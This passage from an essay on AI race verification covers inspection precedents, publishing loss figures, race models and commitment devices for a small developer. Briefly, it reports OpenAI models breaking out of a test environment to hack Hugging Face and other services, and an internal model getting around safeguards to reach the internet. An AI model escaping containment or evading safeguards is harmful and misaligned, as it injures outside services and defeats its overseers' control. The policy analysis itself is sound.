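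The following summer, on 5 July 1989, American scientists placed a radiation detector on the closed launch tube of a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They recorded gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from the missile's nuclear warhead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A Soviet team also detected the warhead from a helicopter tens of metres away. The experiment showed that inspectors could confirm a warhead's presence without opening anything. The method was much less reliable for confirming that a ship carried no warhead, because heavy shielding can hide one and a ship has many places to put it.

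The detector also collected more information than the visitors needed, since a detailed gamma-ray spectrum contains clues to a warhead's design. American and Russian laboratories later worked on an "information barrier", a sealed computer that analyses the spectrum and shows the inspector only a red or green light. The program that prints three totals at the example company would do the same job, but both sides must trust the machine. The Black Sea measurements had little immediate effect on policy. The US Navy still refused to say which ships carried nuclear weapons, and after 1991 both countries withdrew most of theirs from ships through unilateral announcements, without inspections.

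Argentina and Brazil built trust through visits that involved no measurements. Both had run secret enrichment programmes under military rule and had recently returned to civilian government. President Raúl Alfonsín showed his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Sarney showed Alfonsín Brazil's new plant at Iperó in April 1988 and visited an Argentine reprocessing facility that November. These tours proved little. A Brazilian newspaper had reported in 1986 that the military had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo that appeared suitable for a nuclear test, and the shaft stayed open until President Fernando Collor ceremonially closed it in September 1990.

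The tours did give Argentine and Brazilian officials and scientists a reason to keep meeting. In 1991 the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and they also accepted international inspections. The tours probably helped, but both governments already wanted better relations and neither expected an attack from the other. A small developer can therefore reasonably start with a tour if its rival is willing to talk. It should set a date for a stronger measure while goodwill lasts, because a rival that expects deception will learn almost nothing from a tour.

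The inspectors on the biological visits of the early 1990s were far more expert, but the visits ended badly. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a huge secret weapons programme inside civilian institutes. In January 1991, American and British specialists visited four of them. They saw a steel chamber that looked to them like a place to test explosive devices, and more fermentation capacity than any civilian need they could think of. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a researcher told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox, but senior officials then denied it. The hosts kept some rooms closed and offered peaceful explanations for the rest.

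Soviet specialists visited four American sites that December. One of them, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he went home convinced that the United States had no such weapons programme, though his government officially concluded that it did. He defected in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Inspectors saw more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The talks then stalled over access to Russia's military laboratories, which the visitors never saw, and for decades the American government continued to express doubt in its reports that the programme had ended.

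Much of the difficulty was that the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks of a germ and regrow them from a tiny sample. The inspectors therefore had nothing to measure comparable to a nuclear test's yield in kilotons. AI research shares some of this ambiguity, since the same cluster and team can do both safety and capabilities work. But inspectors can calculate the size of a large training run, and the example company would be wise to build its inspections around that number.

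The example company could also face a problem much like that of Russia's closed military laboratories. Suppose it opens its office, logs and staff to inspectors, but its main investor owns a data centre and will not let them in. The inspectors could truthfully report that they found nothing, and a rival would still suspect the data centre. The company should get the investor's consent before it invites anyone, or say at the outset that the investor has refused.

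## Publishing research, models and capability figures

An inspector's report convinces only people who trust the inspector. A developer can also publish its work so that anyone can examine it. "Openness" can refer to four different acts: publishing safety research, publishing capabilities methods (techniques that make models more capable), releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run it), and reporting the company's internal measurements of how capable its models are.

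| Act | Cost to a benign developer | Cost to a racing developer | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Staff time | Staff time | Declared compute used as stated, weakly |
| Publishing capabilities methods | A commercial advantage | The lead its plan depends on | No secret transfers, for those methods only |
| Releasing model weights | Lost sales, some blame for misuse | Little, if it has a better model in reserve | No hidden model far ahead, partly |
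| Reporting internal measurements | Rivals learn where it stands | Exposure, or a lie that somebody may catch | No hidden model far ahead; a change visible in time |

None of them does much for the claim that a company has no undeclared compute.

### What a racing company could safely publish

Safety papers alone are weak evidence that a company is not racing. A racing company with 40 staff could assign five of them to safety research and let them publish everything, while the other 35 carried on as before. This would be possible even if the five were sincere. Safety papers are better evidence when they help to account for compute. Suppose the example company reported 1,327,000 chip-hours as other R&D for one quarter, and its papers describe experiments that used 900,000 of them. If the job records match the papers, an auditor only needs to ask about the remaining 427,000.

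Publishing a capabilities method hurts a racing company more than one that isn't racing, because it gives competitors the advantage the racing company was counting on. It also removes any reason to pass the method secretly to a larger lab, which can now read it for free. But if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a racing company loses little by publishing a method a year after adopting it. Observers should therefore ask when the company first used the method and check the answer against its job records.

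The drawback of publishing a method is that everyone else can use it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which then had fewer than 200 employees, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model. Developers around the world began copying the approach within weeks. DeepSeek had been unusually open, but many Americans took the release as a sign that China was catching up, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. A small developer that gives away a strong method may show that it isn't hoarding an advantage but also speed up the race.

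Released weights are the only form of publication that outsiders can test without the developer's help. Outsiders can also estimate the compute used to train the model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or about ten days on the example company's cluster. One such release a year would account for less than 3% of the cluster's annual capacity. A release is also permanent, so the developer can't recall the weights if somebody strips out the safeguards.

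### What stays unpublished

Publishing papers and models does not show that a company has disclosed everything, because observers see only what it chose to release. The same problem is well documented in medicine. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues searched the journals for 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive, because the companies had mostly left out disappointing results or presented them in a flattering way.

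Turner's group could measure the gap because it had a list of trials to compare with the journals. A developer could create a similar list of its training runs. Before each run above 10^23 operations, the example company would send a third party a fingerprint of its plan. Its cluster could finish only about 60 runs of that size in a quarter, so the list would stay short. The company would later list each run as published or withheld, with a reason. Readers would know how many runs were withheld but nothing about their content, and an auditor could check the list against the provider's invoices. The list would omit experiments below the threshold, which is a real weakness because a small developer's best ideas may come from them.

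### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of log-perplexity, also called loss, for 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The evaluator does this for every token in the test text and averages the scores, with a lower average meaning better prediction.

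The figures for several well-known models are close together. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives them alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
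| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An average log-perplexity of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A year's progress would raise the typical probability by less than one percentage point at the older rate, and from 41% to 47% at the newer one.

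Some of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, partly because the test text was code and newer models train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test text.

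As Pachocki acknowledged, the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Within days, a forum user had used them to reconstruct part of the company's research history. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) matched the bend to a model that OpenAI's president had described as two years of research coming together. gw inferred that OpenAI had fixed a long-standing problem with pretraining, applied the accumulated improvements all at once and then scaled up, with five or six months between major base models. A rival lab with better information could presumably infer more.

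OpenAI's disclosure is credible partly because it made the company look more dangerous. A developer that wanted to seem slow would be unlikely to publish a chart showing its progress speeding up sevenfold, although one that wanted to impress investors might. The example company, by contrast, would publish figures to show that it is far behind, which is what a company that was secretly racing would want people to believe.

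### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He supported sharing such data but not basing a limit on loss alone, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum, and that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

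He proposed three other measures:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Auditors inside each lab would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) picks out two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining: labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

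An observer who suspects a hidden model wants an upper limit on its capabilities, so Kaplan's objection is even more serious for a small developer than for OpenAI. This is because a company with 2,048 chips would probably download an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning instead of pretraining a frontier model. The loss it truthfully reported would be that of a base model that was already public.

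In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. With log-perplexity held constant, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, but a small developer would start from open-weight ones.

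### How a small developer could report the same figures

Ivanov's method is a good template because it avoids most of the disputes over OpenAI's chart. He used web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences in how models divide text. The example company could adapt it in four steps:

1. A neutral evaluator collects recent text that none of the models could have seen and keeps it private until the test.
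2. The company gives the evaluator a dated list of all its base models, and the evaluator checks the list against the job records.
3. The evaluator runs those models and several open-weight ones on the text, and reports the error per character instead of per token.
4. The evaluator also gives the finished models a capability test, since loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning added.

The open-weight models serve as a reference point. Kaplan pointed out that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves, because each lab used its own data and units. Outsiders could not interpret the example company's figure of 0.95 on its own, but they could understand that its best base model predicts text slightly worse than a model they can download.

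The test takes little compute. Running a model with 70 billion parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, or roughly one chip-hour. A racing company can run it as easily as a benign one, so how far the figure can be trusted depends on how well it is checked.

Without an auditor, the company could cheat in too many ways. It could leave its best model off the list, test an old version, or choose text that its model predicts badly. OpenAI used code from its private codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A developer can also make a strong model look weak. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Most benchmark safeguards are meant to catch companies that exaggerate their scores, but a racing company would want to understate them.

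Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of benign companies and 75% of racing ones would publish an unaudited figure showing that they are behind. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that a company was racing would lower it to 19% after seeing such a figure. If an evaluator chose the text and checked the list of models, perhaps only 25% of racing companies would agree, and the observer's estimate would fall to 7%.

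Observers can easily check what a startup tells rivals against what it tells investors. A startup that tells rivals it is far behind still has to tell investors that it is doing well. If its auditor may read its investor presentations, the company can't easily give the two audiences different figures.

### What silence gives away

A halt in publishing can also reveal secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and published the result in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, and the physicists who used to write about it had stopped publishing almost entirely. Flyorov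 concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

Flyorov was right to infer a secret American programme from the gap in the journals. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold their fission papers so that Germany would not learn from them. This kept the details secret but revealed that the programme existed. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in the autumn of 1942. Flyorov's letter was probably not the main reason, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British project since 1941.

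Flyorov's inference worked because he knew how much physicists normally published on fission. They had published about a hundred papers in 1939 alone, so the sudden silence needed an explanation. An observer can infer much less from the silence of a company that has never published much. Suppose 90% of racing companies and 70% of benign ones never publish their methods. An observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is racing should raise that estimate only to 24% on learning that it never publishes its methods. Now suppose that, among companies that used to publish regularly, 60% of those that begin racing stop abruptly, while only 10% of benign ones do. A sudden stop should then raise the same 20% estimate to 60%.

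Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024, has published very little. It announced at the start that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, and within three months it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. Its goal is public, but outsiders have hardly any way to tell how close it is. Its silence is weak evidence about whether it is racing, because a company that was racing would keep quiet, and so would one that wanted to avoid commercial pressure or to keep dangerous methods from spreading. Silence is also normal now, since the large labs have published much less about their methods since about 2023.

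Observers can still do what Flyorov did and watch individuals. If six researchers who used to publish every few months join a small company and all stop publishing, they are probably busy with something they aren't disclosing, though it could be a startup's ordinary product work. A developer can guard against this inference by setting its publication policy before it has anything to hide. The example company might promise to publish a paper on each new method twelve months after first using it, and to state how many papers it is withholding for safety reasons. It would then have to explain any departure from this pattern, but a quarter without papers would no longer alarm observers.

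### When disclosure makes a race worse

A developer's capability figures may do harm even if they are accurate and everybody believes them. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies this with a model in which each of several teams has some level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster, in which everybody gets nothing. The teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they would mind if another team won safely. At full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

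The three authors compared teams that know nothing about capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They found that information tends to increase the danger, because a team that learns it is slightly behind can see that cutting safety might win the race. With no information about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and μ is the highest possible capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ equal to 1.

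| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at full enmity | Chance of disaster at half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Real companies know roughly how capable they are, so disclosure moves them from the second row to the third. In this example, that makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the danger at half enmity. The model therefore gives less reason to avoid openness than its headline result suggests. In the model, the danger also falls when a company leaves the race. At full enmity, when each team knows its own capability, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. A small developer therefore does some good if it convinces others it isn't competing, even if publishing its exact position wouldn't help.

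Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took up the same question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Their model also has a trade-off between safety and speed, but a lead makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it, and they varied how much difference a small lead makes. They found that a competitor has less reason to take risks when it discovers it is far ahead or far behind, and more when it discovers the race is close. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive small leads are. By this reasoning, a developer that is far behind can safely say so, but one that has nearly caught up, even by accident, should be much more careful about whom it tells.

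A company can also reveal its position in the race without stating it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that may find proof of a dangerous capability during a safety evaluation and can then publish a warning, at some cost, or keep quiet. The warning proves that the danger exists and prompts outside defenders to fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone. A rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up. The danger gives the rival a reason not to rush. But advanced labs find dangerous capabilities more often, so the rival also learns that the lab is probably ahead and that there is more to gain by catching up.

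Advanced labs have the most to lose from being chased, so in the model they withhold warnings more often than other labs. Rivals take this into account and don't always speed up after a warning. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger, 70% of those findings come from advanced labs, and the rival is willing to speed up if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the sender is advanced. The first two columns below differ in how much a lab gains from reporting, in arbitrary units. The third adds a confidential channel that the rival can't see but that reaches fewer defenders.

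| | Gain of 4 | Gain of 7 | Gain of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a danger they found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other labs that report a danger they found | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Rewarding labs for publishing more warnings can thus do more harm than good. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a lab would also suffer from an accident and would keep quiet if it expected a warning to make one more likely. The confidential channel helps because it lets advanced labs report without rivals chasing them. Ding assumes that the channel never leaks, which may be optimistic.

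Labs seem to respond to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Rivals may also disbelieve a warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) has two labs that each run a private warning system and decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. Both may set too high a risk threshold for acting, for fear of losing their place in the race, so that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. Sharing only the most alarming evidence makes matters worse, because the other lab suspects the sender of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. A warning is most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify it independently. If the example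 company finds a dangerous capability, it should therefore try to reproduce the finding on an open-weight model, so that rivals can repeat the test themselves.

### When to tell a third party instead

The example company can publish anything that shows it is well behind, and anything that outsiders can check without learning how to build something better. That covers most safety research, the number of training runs it has withheld, and a comparison with open-weight models that it doesn't come close to beating. The company should use a neutral third party instead of publishing when a figure would show that it is near the frontier, when a method would help others more than its publication would reassure them, or when observers could verify a claim only by seeing what the company needs to keep secret. It should report a weakness in other people's software first to whoever can fix it.

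The third party has to choose carefully what it passes on. METR's report on Anthropic included a graph of capability scores for the company's internal models under neutral labels. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and guessed that each pair shared a base model. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which dprkay converted to about three weeks of progress. dprkay also guessed which product line a third unnamed model belonged to.

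Publishing a ceiling reveals less than publishing a graph. The example company's evaluator could publish one sentence on the same day each quarter: "No model inside the company scores more than three points above the best open-weight model." The sentence would be the same whether the company was one point ahead or thirty behind, so rivals couldn't work out its position or the date of its latest training run. If the company exceeded the ceiling, the evaluator would have to omit the sentence, and other labs would know by the end of the quarter that the company had exceeded it and become a serious competitor. By Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's reasoning, some of them might then speed up. The company should agree in advance on how to handle this, perhaps with a private briefing for the other labs before the sentence is due.

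## Giving up options and binding the company

A clean audit describes what a company has done, but its founders could still change course next month. As evidence of its intentions, a developer can give up something a racing company would want to keep. It can also arrange for somebody else to stop or punish it if it breaks its word.

### Holding back

A developer can delay a release, cap the share of compute it spends on capabilities R&D, refuse chips or investment that come with a demand for speed, or wait before using a new model in its own research. Delaying a release is the weakest evidence against covert racing, because a company racing in secret may not want to release its model and can keep using it internally. Such a company loses more by refusing chips or by keeping its best model out of its research.

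The best-known early example is a delayed release. In a 2023 brief, CSET compared how Anthropic and OpenAI had handled their language models. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products. OpenAI published a long "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. CSET treated both as costly signals, classing Anthropic's lost revenue as an instalment cost, but judged that the excitement over ChatGPT had drowned out OpenAI's card. Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to the comparison.

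The delay cost Anthropic early sales, but it was a poor guide to the company's later pace, since Anthropic was one of the leaders of the race by 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it starts improving the next one. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that a law require 60 to 90 days.

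Observers disagree about how much a developer gives up by doing this. In a passage StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the company keeps to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

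| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated more simply that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of human control, six 14-day waits add up to an 84-day delay. Häggström also objected that Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it unless competitors do.

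Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, so the rise does not measure the cost of the delay. Moving staff may have been a larger sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

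OpenAI held back some training after accidents. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training continued. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

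OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the delay came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that their proposal for shared limits does not specify who would check that labs comply or what would happen if they didn't.

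The length of a pause does not show how much revenue or competitive ground a company gave up. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to read as evidence of intent, because even a company that cared only about speed would have reason to stop when its models were attacking other firms. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which, if true, would make it better evidence. But Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances not obvious from outside sometimes force Anthropic to act.

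A company may even pause as part of a plan to win the race. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the race. If so, a pause would look the same from a racing company as from a cautious one. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

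### What a company of 40 can really give up

A sacrifice is informative only if the company could have done what it gives up and a racing company would have wanted to do it. The example company could promise not to train a model with 10^26 operations this year, but its cluster would need nearly four years to train one. A racing company of the same size could make the same promise without giving anything up, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

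| Sacrifice | Could the company have done it? | Loss if benign | Loss if racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations this year | No | None | None |
| Releasing its product three months late | Yes | Sales | Little |
| Cutting capabilities R&D from 45% to 25% of compute | Yes | A slower product | Nearly half its declared research capacity |
| Refusing $100 million that comes with a deadline | Yes, if the offer was real | Growth | The cluster its plan needs |
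| Waiting 60 days before using new AI models for capabilities R&D | Yes | Slower engineering | Its best research help |

A refused offer is probably the clearest of these signals. Suppose an investor offers the company $100 million on condition that it trains a frontier model within a year, and the founders decline. At $2 per chip-hour, the money would have rented about 5,700 chips for that year, nearly three times as many as the company has. An auditor could read the offer and ask the investor to confirm it. The auditor should also check that the investor had the money, since a friendly fund could make an offer that both sides knew the founders would refuse.

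Most benign startups would accept $100 million, so accepting it is only weak evidence of racing. If 40% of benign companies and 10% of racing ones would refuse the money (invented figures), a refusal lowers the estimated probability that a company is racing from 20% to about 6%, while an acceptance raises it only to 27%.

The cap on capabilities R&D would free about 885,000 chip-hours a quarter, the equivalent of 410 chips running continuously. An auditor can check the cap with the same records as a compute disclosure, but it is worthless if the company has chips that those records don't cover.

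Anthropic's waiting period covers a company's own new models, but a firm of 40 probably gets its strongest research help from models it buys, so the commitment needs changing to fit a small developer. The example company could promise to wait 60 days after a vendor releases a stronger model before using it for capabilities R&D. If vendors release one every two months, the company would always be about one model behind. Vendors' usage records could confirm that the company kept the promise on its own accounts, but an employee could get around it with a personal account.

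### Promises that companies have loosened

A company that is holding back can later stop, and several AI companies have revised promises that nobody outside could enforce. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received that much. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Two months later OpenAI wrote in its revised safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision, which lets the least careful developer lower everybody's standard.

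Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because it thought stopping would achieve little while competitors carried on. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. A company may therefore show restraint without having promised it, but Anthropic's rivals could not have counted on that delay.

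Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a company that writes a safety policy early will get things wrong. But outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a convenient one if the company is the only judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's first pacing essay on these grounds, saying Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He added that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

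### Who could enforce the promise

A small developer therefore needs an enforcer who can resist pressure from the company. The table outlines how the main devices hold up under American law when the company wants to amend the promise, is acquired, or runs short of money.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Amendment | Acquisition | Financial distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit charter | Larger shareholders | A majority vote can remove it | A buyer can hire the staff and leave the charter behind | Directors can put survival first |
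| Investor agreement | The investors who signed | Needs their consent | Usually ends with the sale | Investors may waive it to save their money |
| Customer or supplier contract | The other party | Needs its consent | Often passes to the buyer | A bankruptcy court may let the company abandon it |
| Filing with liability for false statements | Regulators, prosecutors, deceived investors | Nobody can amend a past statement | Signers stay liable | Signers stay liable |
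| Money in escrow | An escrow agent, on an auditor's finding | Needs the beneficiary's consent | Stays in place | Creditors can claim only what the company would have got back |
| Promise of public notice | Whoever holds a contract or deposit behind it | Notice has to come first | The buyer has to adopt it | Cash may run out before the notice period ends |
| Clause to stop and help a leading project | Usually nobody | The company can rewrite it | The buyer may be a rival of that project | A failing company may welcome it |

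**Charters.** A Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into its charter. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce this balance, so rival labs and the public cannot. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to drop the status. The example company could make its charter harder to change by giving a nonprofit one special share with a veto over changes to the clause on racing.

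OpenAI has stronger enforcers because a charity controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let the company restructure in October 2025 after it accepted conditions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety questions. No charity controls an ordinary startup, so attorneys general don't supervise it in this way.

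Even a strong charter binds only the company. Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation with about 70 employees when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, without buying the company. Inflection's charter did not apply to the researchers' work at Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the race. A small developer can't prevent this by forbidding its staff to join a competitor, because California courts generally refuse to enforce such terms.

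**Contracts.** Investors are unreliable enforcers because most of them would profit from a successful race. A philanthropic lender that can recall its loan is more reliable. Customers can cancel a contract if the developer breaks a promise, but they are unlikely to give up a good product over a training run that did them no harm. The developer's supplier is better placed to enforce a limit, and the example company's cloud provider could agree to rent it no more than 2,048 chips unless the company has given 90 days' public notice. Enforcing this limit would lose the provider sales, so an auditor should also be a party to the contract, with the right to enforce it.

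**Filings.** Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, and a company that lies to investors while selling shares can face fraud claims even if it is private. The people who sign may be personally liable, even after the company goes bankrupt. However, a promise that was honest when the founders made it does not become a false statement when they break it. The company can instead file facts at regular intervals, such as "In the last quarter we started no training run above 10^24 operations." Each time, the founders must either tell the truth or commit an offence. Repetition also helps if the founders' intentions change, which is why Patell and Guest see some value in continuous diplomacy between states.

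**Escrow.** Patell and Guest think a deposit that the sender forfeits if it breaks its promise is among the more promising signals, though an unfamiliar one, because it works even if the audience doesn't want to punish the sender. Suppose racing is worth $10 million to the example company and an auditor has a 50% chance of detecting it. The deposit then has to exceed $20 million, about five months of the company's spending on chips and salaries. If the company could have earned 10% on that money and the escrow account pays 4%, a company that is not racing loses $1.2 million a year.

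A deposit in shares keeps up better with a company's growth. If the founders would forfeit a fraction *f* of their shares, and racing would multiply the company's value by *m*, racing pays only when:

(1 − *f*) × *m* > 1

Founders who would forfeit half their shares for racing gain from it only if it more than doubles the company's value. If they would forfeit 90%, the value must increase more than tenfold. A $20 million cash deposit at a company worth $100 million deters racing only if racing would raise the company's value by 20% or less. These calculations assume that the auditor always detects a breach. American courts may refuse to enforce a forfeiture far larger than the harm it compensates for, so the company would need a lawyer to set up the arrangement, perhaps as a trust that pays a charity unless the auditor certifies compliance.

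**Notice.** A promise to announce any change of course directly supports the claim that others would see the change in time, and a benign company gives up very little by making it. The example company might promise 90 days' notice before it rents more chips, starts a training run above 10^25 operations, sells itself or lets another company hire its research team. It should keep about $12 million in reserve to cover its costs for those 90 days. Without the reserve, a company running out of money would have to break the promise to accept a rescue offer that expired within days.

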